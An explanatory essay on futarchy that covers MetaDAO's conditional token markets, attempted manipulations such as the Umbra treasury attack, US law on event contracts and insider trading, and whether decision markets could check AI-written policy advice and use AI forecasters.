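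Trading lasts three days. The software then compares time-weighted average prices, which weight each price by how long it lasted. If the pass-token trades at $1.00 for 71 hours and someone doubles its price for the last hour, the average is only (71 × $1.00 + 1 × $2.00) / 72, or about $1.01. The software also limits how far each update can move the average. Neodyme's auditors noticed that the averaging continued after the deadline until somebody closed the proposal, so a late price move could still flip the result. MetaDAO accepted that risk at the time.

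Because the developer is an outsider, the pass average must be at least 3 per cent above the fail average. For this DAO, 3 per cent is $300,000, so traders must think that her $60,000 feature is worth at least $360,000. A proposal from the DAO's own team passes unless the pass average is more than 3 per cent below the fail average, which means the team can carry out a plan that traders expect to cost holders $200,000. (MetaDAO's early proposals had a ten-day trading period and a 5 per cent margin, according to Helius.)

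If the proposal clears the margin, anyone can trigger the last step, in which the software pays the developer without needing a board's approval. However, MetaDAO keeps the power to overrule the markets in extreme cases while it considers the system a beta.

If the proposal passes, pass-dollars and pass-tokens convert one for one into real dollars and tokens, and the fail versions become worthless. Anyone who traded only in the fail market therefore gets back what they put in. If the proposal fails, the reverse happens.

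### The token's price as the measure of success

A trader might buy pass-tokens at $1.02 because she thinks they are worth $1.10. If the proposal passes, they immediately become ordinary tokens, and she can sell them the same day. In the congestion-charge market, she would have had to wait five years for the statistics office to publish W. Asset futarchy doesn't depend on a statistics office or on a welfare formula that a legislature could tamper with.

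Someone still has to judge the long-run effects. Whoever buys the trader's tokens is guessing about the DAO's future, and so is the next buyer. The trader's payoff depends on what the next buyer will pay, so if everyone makes the same mistake about a proposal, traders who sell before the mistake shows up in the price lose nothing.

Token prices also swing widely. MetaDAO's pseudonymous founder, Proph3t, says in Solana Compass' *What is Futarchy?* that people may not bother to trade on a proposal that would add 5 per cent to the token's value when the token could double or halve over the same few days. Comparing the pass price with the fail price removes swings that affect both, but a trader who has bought tokens is still exposed to them.

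A token's price reflects only what its buyers will pay for. *Prediction Markets’ Next Frontier*, from the research arm of the digital-asset company Galaxy, argues that the method works only if holders have a real claim on the value that a decision creates, and that many crypto tokens don't give them one. If a blockchain's token doesn't gain value when applications on that blockchain succeed, its price cannot indicate which applications deserve grants. Galaxy also thinks decision markets are a poor fit for goals like community spirit, and expects these markets to spread through new organisations that design their tokens for the purpose.

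Strnad is more hopeful. He argues that for what he calls economic DAOs, the right decision is arguably the one that maximises the token price, because the price can reflect things such as the value people place on taking part. The price can reflect buyers' values but not harm to people who own no tokens, so a plan that made money by cheating customers would pass if traders thought the DAO would get away with it. An academic case study, *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024), concludes that market-based voting suits MetaDAO because MetaDAO's main aim is a higher token price, but leaves open whether it would suit other organisations. In an asset futarchy, nobody votes on values, as they would under Hanson's slogan, because the founders settle them when they issue the token.

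### What the markets have decided

In October 2026, Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* counted 22 DAOs that governed $50.5 million through decision markets, an average of about $2.3 million. Solana Compass reports that MetaDAO's own documents list 96 proposals for 14 organisations since November 2023.

The amounts traded have been small. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* found 10,318 trades worth $2.26 million between May 2024 and early 2025, an average of $219 per trade and 246 trades per proposal. That comes to roughly $54,000 per proposal. Galaxy compares this with two large voting DAOs, where the average vote carried more than $450,000 worth of tokens, and infers that small participants have more influence under futarchy. This inference is weak because one rich trader can make many small trades. Sanctum, a finance project that has moved all its governance to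 MetaDAO's markets, drew 1,648 participants over four proposals, though Galaxy warns that some may have come hoping for free tokens.

Most of the decisions concern money. DAOs have used the markets to decide whether to pay contractors, sell tokens, or share revenue with holders. In September 2026 Sanctum used one to approve destroying 259 million of its own tokens, about a quarter of the supply. MetaDAO hired Robin Hanson as an adviser in February 2025 after a decision market approved it. When a project raises money through MetaDAO, its team gets a fixed monthly budget and needs a proposal only to spend more, so the markets' role is closer to that of a shareholders' meeting than to that of management.

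Holders can also use the markets to close down a project. The fund mtnCapital raised about $5.7 million in April 2025 and then performed badly. According to Blockworks' *Umbra’s ICO and MetaDAO’s ‘Unruggable’ futarchy take center stage*, holders passed a proposal in September to wind it up and return the money. In June 2026, holders of the project Zinc received $0.15 a token under a similar proposal.

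Helius reports that MetaDAO's third proposal, to create an open market in its token, META, went ahead even though Proph3t, a founder, opposed it. He thought it would add 5 to 15 per cent to the token's value, while the pass market priced META at more than twice its price at the time. Helius offers this as proof that insiders cannot dictate the result. The market's estimate was also very different from that of the person who knew most about the project.

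Several refusals involved outsiders who wanted to buy tokens. The investment firm Pantera Capital failed to get approval to buy $50,000 worth. In October 2025, MetaDAO's team proposed to sell $6 million of new META to two venture capital firms at about 30 per cent below the market price. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that people traded $878,800 on the question and the proposal failed. A founder of one of the firms later conceded that the discount was too big. He also thought it was a mistake to put exact terms to the market, and suggested that the team should in future get approval for a price range and negotiate privately within it. A plan to swap $150,000 into another currency token also failed, after 53 people made 688 trades, according to ChainCatcher's *The proposal of the Solana ecological governance experimental project MetaDAO*.

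### The Hawkins case

The best-known rejected proposal is MetaDAO's sixth. Ben Hawkins, who worked for the foundation behind the Solana blockchain, asked to buy 1,500 new META for $50,000, or $33.33 each, when the token was trading at $55 to $60. Proph3t says Hawkins "spent $250,000" in the pass market trying to get the proposal passed, and that it failed because other traders sold to him.

Paying $250,000 for the discount would have made little sense, since it was worth between about $32,500 and $40,000. But the vault refunded Hawkins's bids when the proposal failed. If it had passed, he would have owned META bought at inflated prices, so he still would not have lost the whole sum. Helius's wording, that he "committed" more than $250,000, is therefore more accurate than saying he lost it. The figure measures how much buying the other traders had to absorb.

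The story comes mainly from the project itself. Proph3t told it in interviews, and MetaDAO repeats it in a list of answers for prospective clients, which links to Hawkins's post about "stress testing" futarchy. These accounts give a total but not the trades behind it. MetaDAO openly admits that the defence has limits, saying that anyone with enough capital can pass or fail any proposal, though doing so costs more when the proposal is less popular. Hawkins tried again with a smaller purchase of 500 META, which also failed.

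### The attempt on Umbra's treasury

A later attack is better documented. On 31 July 2026, someone proposed that Umbra, a privacy project that had raised money through MetaDAO, send $1.57 million, almost its entire treasury, to the proposer's account. Blockworks Research's *The Market Said No* reconstructs the trading. The attacker first made a series of small purchases to raise the pass price, then sold $103,600 worth in the fail market, which drove the fail price down to $0.26. Other traders responded with an $86,000 sale in the pass market and 67 more trades in the next eight minutes. The pass price dropped below the fail price, and the attacker stopped trading soon afterwards. The pass price finished 17 per cent below the fail price. The 237 trades totalled about $358,000, including around $135,000 by the attacker.

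The defenders made money only on the fail-tokens they had bought cheaply, because the proposal's failure cancelled every trade in the pass market, including the $86,000 sale that reversed the price move. Blockworks Research is therefore only half right to credit the profit motive, on the grounds that traders could sell the overpriced pass-tokens, buy the cheap fail-tokens, and keep the difference when the proposal failed. If the attacker had only bought pass-tokens, nobody would have earned anything by stopping the theft, though holders would still have wanted to protect their own tokens.

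A comment on *Votes as buy orders*, a proposal on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes the general problem that if everyone expects a proposal to fail, nobody has a reason to commit money against it, so a few bad proposals must get through. The comment suggests charging proposers a fee of 1 per cent of the money they ask for. Umbra's attacker would have paid $15,700, which might not have been much of a deterrent. Even if it had cost the entire $135,000, the attack would have been worth trying with a 9 per cent chance of success.

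Token voting can have worse results. In July 2026, an attacker bought about $4.4 million worth of tokens in another group, BonkDAO, and approved their own proposal in a vote where hardly anyone else took part. Blockworks Research estimates that the attacker took $20 million. Two incidents are too few to establish which system is safer, but Umbra's defenders needed only a few hours and a modest amount of capital, while BonkDAO's holders would have had to vote in large numbers to block the proposal.

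Umbra's case was also easy, since any trader could see that giving away the treasury would lower the token's price. It is harder for a market to stop a proposal that sounds reasonable but wastes 2 per cent of a DAO's value.

### Winning approval without creating value

In August 2026, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on the same forum, explained how someone might profit from such proposals. Its hypothetical examples use a token that trades at $1.00 in the fail market and a rule that the pass price must be at least 2 per cent higher.

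In one example, a proposer asks for $1 million for consulting work that the DAO doesn't need. Informed traders think that the token will be worth $0.98 if the proposal passes. The proposer keeps the pass price at $1.02 by buying every pass-token that anyone offers for less, and so overpays by $0.04 on each. The scheme stops being profitable when

$1,000,000 / $0.04 = 25 million

tokens have come in from opponents. If they sell only 10 million, the proposer loses $400,000 on the tokens, collects the $1 million, and is $600,000 ahead. If the proposal fails, the exchange cancels the purchases and the proposer has lost almost nothing.

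If the token loses 2 per cent of its value only because $1 million is gone, the DAO is worth $50 million, and holders would have to sell 25 million tokens, half of all those in existence. If a payment takes a fraction x of the DAO's value and the margin is h, the share they have to sell is x / (h + x). With a 2 per cent margin, a payment of 0.5 per cent would require opponents to sell a fifth of the tokens, but each of them would have much less reason to do so. MetaDAO's 3 per cent margin for outsiders would reduce the 25 million to 20 million. A proposal by the DAO's own team would need no manipulation, because a pass price of $0.98 is already within the 3 per cent that MetaDAO allows.

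Holders who disapprove of the payment may still not sell. Selling a pass-token means agreeing to give up the token if the proposal passes, and someone who believes the token is worth $1.50 won't sell at $1.02 to avoid a two-cent loss. Traders who own no tokens could lower the price by selling short, but they risk losing money if the proposer knows something they don't.

The proposer has difficulties too. Buying 10 million pass-tokens at $1.02 takes $10.2 million, several times the average treasury in Galaxy's count. The proposer then owns a fifth of the DAO and may not be able to sell the tokens for close to $0.98. This kind of attack seems most practical for someone who wanted a large holding anyway.

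The post describes four other routes:

- The proposer can treat the promised work as optional. Suppose they ask for $300,000 for a partnership that would cost them $180,000 to deliver, and the token is worth $0.99 without it. Holding the price at $1.02 costs three cents a token. If opponents sell 4 million, that is $120,000, so it is cheaper to take the money and skip the work. If they sell 10 million, it is $300,000, so the proposer does the work, and the tokens turn out to be worth their price.

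- A proposal can go to the market while its best feature is still uncertain. A $600,000 advertising campaign is worth $1.2 million if a major exchange joins in, which has a 20 per cent chance, and $100,000 otherwise. On average it loses $280,000. But the exchange's agreement would make the proposal more likely to pass, so traders pay more for pass-tokens than the average justifies. This is the two-coin problem again.

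- Vague terms frighten off opponents. A sceptic thinks that a secretive $750,000 deal is 60 per cent likely to be bad, in which case selling a million pass-tokens at $1.02 earns $26,000. If the hidden terms are good, the same sale loses $60,000. The sceptic expects to lose $8,400 and stays out, although the deal is probably bad.

- A supplier can threaten the DAO. It asks for $500,000 for a service worth $100,000, and says that it will withdraw its existing support if the DAO refuses. The pass price falls to $0.99, but the threat pushes the fail price down to $0.965, so the proposal clears the margin without any manipulation.

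The advertising example is weaker than it looks, because if the exchange announces its decision early enough for the average prices to adjust, the DAO will run the campaign only when it is worth running. The threat is the most troubling of the four, because the traders are right that, once the threat has been made, paying is better than refusing. The DAO would do better with a reputation for never paying, but it cannot build one while it always picks the option with the higher price.

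### Gatekeepers, and the case for doing without them

Some of these problems have partial technical remedies, such as letting outsiders sell short or settling bets only in randomly chosen cases. For the rest, the post recommends human reviewers, who would reject vague proposals, insist on enforceable contracts, and penalise threats. Its author admits that this brings back what DAOs were meant to avoid, since reviewers could approve their own bad proposals and block everyone else's, but knows of no other defence that covers all the problems.

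A reader replied that holders would protect themselves by pricing in future extraction, because once a DAO has paid one useless consultant, others will ask, and there is no obvious place to stop. The reader cited Kleros, a project where someone had asked for a job at above-market pay. The salary might have cost holders 1 or 2 per cent, but the reader would have valued the tokens 5 to 10 per cent lower if the proposal had passed, because passing it would have meant Kleros now hired people for political reasons.

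If holders of the token in the consulting example discounted it more heavily, valuing it at $0.93 after the payment instead of $0.98, the proposer would overpay by nine cents a token, and opposing sales of about 11 million tokens would make the scheme unprofitable.

The author answered that passing one bad proposal doesn't make the next one easier to pass. If its success only reveals that the DAO was already easy to rob, the lower price reflects decision selection bias, since the proposal did not cause the weakness. The author granted that the bias protects the DAO in this case, but noted that randomised settlement, which would fix the advertising problem, would also weaken this protection. A holder who thinks the token is worth 50 per cent more than its price still won't sell just because of a 10 per cent discount.

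Both have a point, and the disagreement is about how many holders are that stubborn. Someone could help settle it by checking which of the proposals that MetaDAO passed delivered what they promised, and how heavily the proposers had bought pass-tokens.

### From tokens to public policy

It is much harder to tell from that record whether the markets' decisions were good. When a proposal fails, nobody finds out what the token would have been worth if it had passed. When one passes, the pass-tokens turn into ordinary tokens, so the closing pass price will roughly match the market price a minute later, which confirms only that the software works.

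The $6 million sale to venture capitalists illustrates the difficulty. META rose by more than 16 per cent to over $6.95 after the refusal, but this does not necessarily vindicate the decision, because the discount alone would have cost holders only about 2 per cent. The sale would have added 7 to 8 per cent to the number of tokens. If the DAO started with about 20 million tokens at $6 each, worth $120 million, it would have ended with 21.47 million tokens and $126 million, or $5.87 a token. Either traders feared something much worse than the discount, or most of the rise had another cause, such as the enthusiasm over Umbra's token sale that The Defiant mentions.

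Liquidations are a partial exception. When a failed project offers its holders $0.15 a token in cash, traders know what the pass-token is worth and only have to estimate the value of continuing the project. Asset futarchy is probably most reliable here, but few public policies have a guaranteed cash value.

Proph3t would count it as a success if DAOs that adopt futarchy did better than those that don't. That comparison would be confounded, because founders who agree to let holders take back the treasury are probably more honest or more confident than the rest. Hanson has the more modest hope that MetaDAO will give "hints about what the problems are", and the experiment has already been useful for that. It has shown that software can run conditional markets and carry out the results without an official, that traders will sometimes overrule founders, and that designers have to keep adjusting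 margins, deadlines and trading pools.

A city has no token, so it would lose the speed of asset futarchy, and its traders would have to wait for W to be measured. Its residents also can't sell their share of the city when they dislike a policy, as a token holder can. A wasted $1 million is 2 per cent of a $50 million DAO, but it would be far too small to show up in a welfare measure for a city of any size, so no trader would profit from objecting to it.

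Threats would work in much the same way if markets decided policy. When a company promises to close its factory unless it gets a subsidy, expected welfare without the subsidy falls, and a binding market would approve the payment whenever the closure would do more harm. An elected council can refuse, accepting some harm to the town, to deter other companies from making similar threats.

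## Legal and political limits

In 2003 the US government came within months of opening a market that could have informed its foreign policy. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded the Policy Analysis Market since 2001, and Hanson helped design it. Traders would have forecast military activity, political stability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries, along with American involvement in each, and could also have bet on combinations of these.

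Hanson's 2002 slides show how such combinations could help a government decide whether to move its troops. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the troops move costs 30 cents, and one that pays $1 if they move and war follows costs 12 cents. Traders then put the chance of war at 40 per cent if the troops move (12 ÷ 30). A contract on the troops staying would cost 70 cents, so if one on their staying and war following costs 7 cents, the chance of war if they stay is 10 per cent (7 ÷ 70). Some of that gap would be selection bias, since governments move troops when they already expect a war.

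On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market as a betting parlour for terrorism. Its website had given the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king as examples of events people might trade on. The senators thought it was immoral to bet on such events, and critics added that terrorists could profit from their own attacks. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day, before anyone had traded.

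Hanson has maintained since then that the examples misrepresented a project about broad trends, and that the planned stakes were too small to make an attack profitable. Small stakes reasonably address the worry about profit, but they also give traders little reason to do research. They don't address the objection that betting on deaths is wrong regardless of the amount. That objection could apply to many policy markets, including Hanson's example of an aid agency that funds whichever projects traders expect to reduce mortality most.

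### What Americans may bet on

The Commodity Exchange Act, the federal law on futures and similar contracts, covers payments that depend on an event with a potential "financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A bet on W, the welfare measure in the congestion-charge example, easily qualifies. Lawyers call such a bet an event contract, and anyone who offers one to the public must register as an exchange with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). *Congress Urged to Act on Prediction Markets* (Basar, 2026) reports that Kalshi took two and a half years to get its licence and another year and a half to launch. A city would do better to ask an existing exchange to list its contracts.

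A registered exchange can list a contract one business day after certifying that the contract complies with the law. One requirement is that the contract not be readily susceptible to manipulation. A binding market could have trouble meeting it, because anyone who moves the price may also change the decision, and therefore which bets count.

In 2010 Congress let the CFTC bar event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, said she wanted to prevent markets that would "allow citizens to profit from devastating events". Much the same objection had ended the Policy Analysis Market.

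The CFTC blocked election contracts in 2012 and again in 2023, when it stopped Kalshi from listing contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. It argued that betting on an election was gaming, and that people might trade to make a party look more popular than it was. Kalshi sued, and in *KalshiEX v. CFTC* (2024), Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington ruled that gaming means playing games and that an election isn't a game. She reasoned that if gaming meant staking money on an uncertain event, every event contract would be gaming. She did not decide whether election contracts were good for the public. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

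The CFTC has since reversed its position. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a law firm's guide, reports that a 2024 proposal would have counted elections as gaming. The CFTC withdrew that proposal in February 2026 under a new chairman, Michael Selig. In June it published a very different one, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), which says that the agency's earlier orders against election contracts were wrong.

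On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved the final version of its public-interest test for prediction markets. The agency first asks whether a contract involves one of the listed activities and, if it does, whether the contract is contrary to the public interest, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). A contract involves an activity only if an event within that activity determines the payout. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. Any review must begin within 10 days of a contract's listing and can last up to 90 days, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026).

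The congestion-charge contracts should pass the first step because their payout depends on a council vote and a set of statistics. The June proposal excluded legislative votes, the enactment of laws and measures of GDP from the special rule. In one of its examples, a contract on whether oil will close above $120 a barrel doesn't involve war, even though war affects the price of oil.

Some of Hanson's other examples would face more legal difficulty. In 1999 he proposed a market on the level of crime given gun control, and its payout would depend on how much unlawful activity took place. The troop market would involve war. Neither would be banned automatically, but the CFTC would have to weigh the value of the information against risks such as manipulation and the misuse of secrets.

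Traders in a five-year contract would also face the risk that policy could change again before the contract ends. Under the June proposal, the CFTC may still find a contract unacceptable after trading has begun, and traders' positions would then be closed out. Congress can also ban contracts that the CFTC has approved. In June 2010 the CFTC approved contracts on films' box-office receipts, and Congress outlawed them a month later, before anyone had traded them.

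### The states, Congress and other countries

Many American states regard these exchanges as unlicensed gambling businesses, at least when they offer sports contracts. The CFTC says that federal law gives it exclusive authority over contracts on registered exchanges. In August 2025, a federal judge in Maryland refused to protect Kalshi from that state's regulators. But in *KalshiEX v. Flaherty* (2026), a New Jersey case, the federal Third Circuit appeals court wrote that the Act "grants the CFTC exclusive regulatory authority over event contracts". Lawsuits between exchanges and states were still under way in December 2026.

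The CFTC is trying to settle who regulates prediction markets by writing its claim to exclusive jurisdiction into its rules. Its October proposal covers contracts on politics as well as sports (Law360, *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). A companion rule excluded licensed sports bookmakers from the definition of a swap, the legal category in which the CFTC places these contracts (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). On 3 December the agency proposed 226 pages of protections for small traders, including limits on high-pressure marketing and on promoters who hide their ties to an exchange (Wynn, 2026, *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules*).

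Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, argues that regulators friendly to the industry are misapplying the Act. In April, eight senators asked the CFTC to ban contracts on elections, war and sports. Basar reports that a Kalshi board member and a former CFTC chairman agreed at a conference in September that Congress should decide what these markets may offer. So a city can probably find a lawful way to list a policy contract today, but it can't count on the law staying the same until W comes out.

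Britain treats the same contracts as betting. Licensed bookmakers and betting exchanges there have taken bets on politics for decades, so a market on the congestion charge would mainly need a gambling licence. France licenses online betting only on sports and horse races, and Polymarket blocked French users in 2024 after the gambling regulator began examining it.

### How trials have avoided the problem

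Most experiments with these markets never needed an exchange licence. The Iowa Electronic Markets have operated since 1992 under a no-action letter, in which CFTC staff say they will not recommend enforcement if the market meets certain conditions. PredictIt has had a no-action letter since 2014. Both are small, non-profit and meant for research or teaching, and they limit how much each trader can risk. PredictIt's letter covers elections and other political questions but excludes war, terrorism and assassination.

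A no-action letter is a weak foundation for a long-term policy market. CFTC staff withdrew PredictIt's letter in 2022, while people still held contracts, and the site survived because a federal appeals court intervened. The CFTC issued an amended letter in 2025.

Other organisers have run markets in which traders don't stake their own money. Gambling laws generally apply only when people pay for a chance to win, so a contest with free entry can usually offer prizes. Optimism gave its forecasters play tokens, and the replication market gave each researcher $50. These arrangements suit a trial, but they limit how much anyone can earn by correcting a price, and free tokens attract fake accounts.

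The CFTC notes that some event contracts are based on securities and fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission's jurisdiction. These would probably include Hanson's "dump" and "keep" markets in OldTek's shares, and might include some of MetaDAO's markets if the tokens count as securities.

### Officials who know too much

Hanson's remedy for selection bias needs insiders to trade. In the congestion-charge example, councillors will see a confidential revenue forecast before they vote, and if they trade on it, the prices will reflect it. American law discourages such trading. Laws from 2010 and 2012 bar federal employees and members of Congress from trading futures or swaps for personal gain on confidential information from their jobs. A broader CFTC rule covers anyone who trades on information in breach of a duty, which would include a city official who traded on the revenue forecast.

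The law allows some trading on private knowledge. A farmer who knows her own crop looks good can sell wheat futures, and a delivery firm that knows how it will reroute its vans could trade on W. The ban falls mainly on decision-makers, whose private knowledge causes selection bias because they will use it to decide.

Apart from fairness to other traders, there is a good reason to keep officials from trading. Suppose a councillor thinks the charge will fail and sells 10,000 adopted contracts at 0.62, expecting W to be 0.55. She expects to make $700 if the council adopts the charge and nothing if it doesn't, because the exchange would then refund her. This gives her a financial reason to vote for a policy she believes will do harm. A councillor who buys contracts because she thinks the charge will do better than the price implies would also profit only if it passed, so she too has a financial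 reason to vote for it.

Recent cases have made politicians less tolerant of betting by insiders. In April 2025 Britain's Gambling Commission charged 15 people, including a former aide to the prime minister, with cheating over bets on the date of the 2024 general election. In January 2026 an anonymous Polymarket user made more than $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before American forces captured him. Representative Ritchie Torres then introduced a bill to stop federal officials trading on government policy when they have or could get inside information about it. Selig's testimony to Congress in April had an attached statement on enforcement against insider trading in prediction markets (Selig 2026).

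In its June proposal, the CFTC accepts part of Hanson's reasoning. It says the public can learn little from a price if the only people who know anything about an event, such as where a military attack will take place, are forbidden to trade. But the CFTC treats this as a reason to bar such contracts, whereas Hanson would let insiders trade.

In his 2002 slides, Hanson suggested letting a suspect group trade but making its total trades visible, as a compromise. Other traders who see councillors buying as a group can then judge how much of that reflects knowledge and how much reflects a wish to influence the result. This helps with biased prices, but individual councillors would still have a stake in their own votes. The exchange that won approval for box-office contracts in 2010 was stricter. It let film studios trade if they kept their traders apart from people with inside information, but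 it barred employees who compiled the box-office figures from trading. A city would want at least the same restriction on the statisticians who calculate W.

The council's simplest solution is to publish the revenue forecast before trading begins. The price then reflects the information without any official profiting from it. This doesn't help with military secrets, or with things that councillors know but can't easily write down, such as how a colleague will react to bad news.

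### Money and influence

Hanson listed "Rich more 'votes'" as another problem on his 2002 slides but left it for a different talk. In an election everyone has one vote, but in a market a person with a thousand times as much money can place bets a thousand times as large. Defenders of futarchy reply that the bets concern facts, while voters still choose the goal, and that rich people who bet on mistaken beliefs lose money to those who know better.

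The expected loss from pushing a price can be small compared with what is at stake. Suppose the automated market maker described earlier has b set at $100,000 and the true chance of some outcome is 50 per cent. Someone who pushes the price to 0.60 spends about $22,300 on contracts worth about $20,300 on average, an expected loss of about $2,000. That should discourage a rich person who is merely wrong, but not a property developer who would gain $1 million from the decision. Other traders can earn the $2,000 by pushing the price back, provided they notice and their bets are not cancelled. If a successful push causes the bets to be cancelled, the developer may lose nothing.

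Wealth also affects whose knowledge gets into the price. Residents of a poor district may know better than anyone that closing a bus route will put people out of work, but few of them can lock up savings for five years to bet on it. A speculator could ask them and trade on their answers, if the market is large enough to make that profitable.

A cap on stakes would make traders' influence on the price more equal. With Iowa's limit of $500 per account, it would take 45 people to make the developer's purchase. But it would also take 37 people to push the price back to 0.50, and a single expert who spotted the error could correct very little of it. The cap's net effect depends on whether it is easier to recruit 45 people to distort the price or 37 well-informed traders to correct it.

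Elections are also open to money, through advertising and lobbying, and people who fund a misleading campaign don't automatically lose money for being wrong. So it isn't obvious that markets would give the rich more power than they have now. Some people would object to markets even if they gave the rich less power. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, said at the September conference that her organisation considers elections "too sacred" to trade on. Evidence that market prices are accurate will not persuade someone who feels the same way about laws.

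### Could a government bind itself to a price?

Governments can use an advisory market much as they use an opinion poll or a consultant's report. A binding market is harder to fit into existing law, especially in the form that Hanson proposes for a nation. Under the US Constitution, a bill needs the approval of both houses of Congress and must go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one house overrule the executive on its own. A system in which a bill became law once its market price was high enough would need a constitutional amendment.

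Congress can pass a law whose effect depends on a future event or market price. Since 2013, the yield at an auction of ten-year Treasury notes has determined the interest rate on new federal student loans. A legislature might similarly write out a congestion-charge scheme in full and provide that it takes effect only if the market price conditional on adoption stays above the price conditional on rejection for two weeks.

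Courts would probably ask whether such a law gave public power to private traders. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. Three years later, in *Currin v. Wallace*, it upheld tobacco inspection rules that took effect in a market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for them. The difference was that Congress had written the tobacco rules itself and the growers only decided whether they applied. By that reasoning, one detailed law that takes effect when a market price reaches a set level has a better chance of surviving than a system that can enact any proposal the public submits. But the growers were voting on rules for their own trade, while traders in a policy market could be anonymous and live anywhere.

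Federal agencies have less freedom than Congress because they must usually give reasons for a new regulation and respond to public comments, and courts can overturn arbitrary decisions. A higher market price is a poor reason by that standard, since nobody can say what the price is based on. An agency could still cite the price as one piece of evidence among others. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy partly because the company's role was advisory and the agency made the final decisions.

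Even a lawful commitment may not last, because a legislature generally can't stop a later one from repealing its laws. If traders expect the next council to scrap the charge after a year, the adopted price will reflect one year of charging and four years without it. Councillors could also make a non-binding promise to follow the market. That is legal almost everywhere, but they could change their minds after reading the revenue forecast, so traders would again have to guess what a vote for the charge revealed about the economy.

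## Whether these markets could check policy advice written by AI

A council that can't commit to following a market price can still use the price to test someone else's advice. Suppose the council in the congestion-charge example asks an AI system what to do about traffic. The system recommends charging drivers $8 at rush hour and makes eight claims in support. A decision market can check only some of them.

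| Claim in the AI system's memo | Could a market price it? | When could the bets settle? |
|---|---|---|
| Rush-hour traffic will fall by 15 per cent in the first year | Yes | After one year, if the council adopts the charge |
| W will be 0.62 with the charge | Yes | After five years, if the council adopts it |
| W would be 0.58 without the charge | Yes | After five years, if the council rejects it |
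| The charge will therefore raise W by 0.04 | Only as the gap between two prices | Never, because the city lives through only one branch |
| Diverted lorries have a 1-in-1,000 chance of bringing down an old bridge | Badly | After five years, but the result will reveal almost nothing about the odds |
| Side streets will not get much noisier | Only with a separate contract on noise | When the city measures the noise |
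| No other policy would do more for the same money | Only for policies that have their own markets | Never, for policies the council doesn't try |
| Faster journeys are worth the cost to poorer drivers | No | Never |

The traffic forecast is the easiest to check, because the city already counts cars and traders get their money after a year. If traffic falls by only 5 per cent, the council learns four years early that the adviser misjudged how drivers would respond, and has a reason to doubt the forecast of W too.

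For the bridge, the market is close to useless, and an engineer's inspection would be a much better check. With interest at 4 per cent and a five-year wait, a contract paying $1 if the bridge collapses could reach about 18 cents before anyone gained by betting against it. The outcome won't help much to show whether the true risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, because the chance of five years without a collapse is 99 per cent in the first case and 99.9 per cent in the second.

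If the memo compares the charge only with doing nothing, and the council opens markets on just those two options, the prices won't show that cheaper buses would have done more. Hanson's national design lets anyone pay to add a proposal, and a city could copy that. But no market can check the choice of goal, so the council should be wary of letting one AI system draft both the policy and the formula for W.

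Conditional prices are in one respect easier to trust when the adviser is an AI system. They mislead when the decision will reflect information that traders lack, and nobody can publish everything a human adviser has in mind. With an AI system, the council can publish the memo and all the data it gave the system, and let traders question the same system before they bet.

### AI forecasters and traders

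The main argument for adding a market is that AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people and cost far less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus contest that summer. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. In the 2026 contest, four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

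AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. A few weeks before it ended, de Neufville counted five AI agents in the top ten (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

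Another comparison uses ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute announced the result in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the test left out discussion and updating, which make teams of superforecasters better than individuals.

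A criticism that matters more for policy markets is that a bot can score well on some ForecastBench questions by copying the current price in an existing prediction market, which forecasters can see. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. A new market on a congestion charge has no good price to copy, and if every trader copies whatever price is there, nobody corrects it.

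Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, expects AI to make small markets informative. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes his argument that skilled people won't analyse a question for a few hundred dollars of profit, whereas AI traders could produce fairly good information in a market with $10 of volume. Hanson has argued on the podcast Crazy Wisdom that a market can admit AI traders without checking who or what they are, whereas a voting system has to check that each voter is a real person.

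The arithmetic supports Buterin, because the $1.70 a trader could expect from correcting the adopted price in a small market would not pay for a person's afternoon of research but would pay for a dollar's worth of computing. Cheap research would not shorten the five-year wait, so the city may have to lend the traders their stakes.

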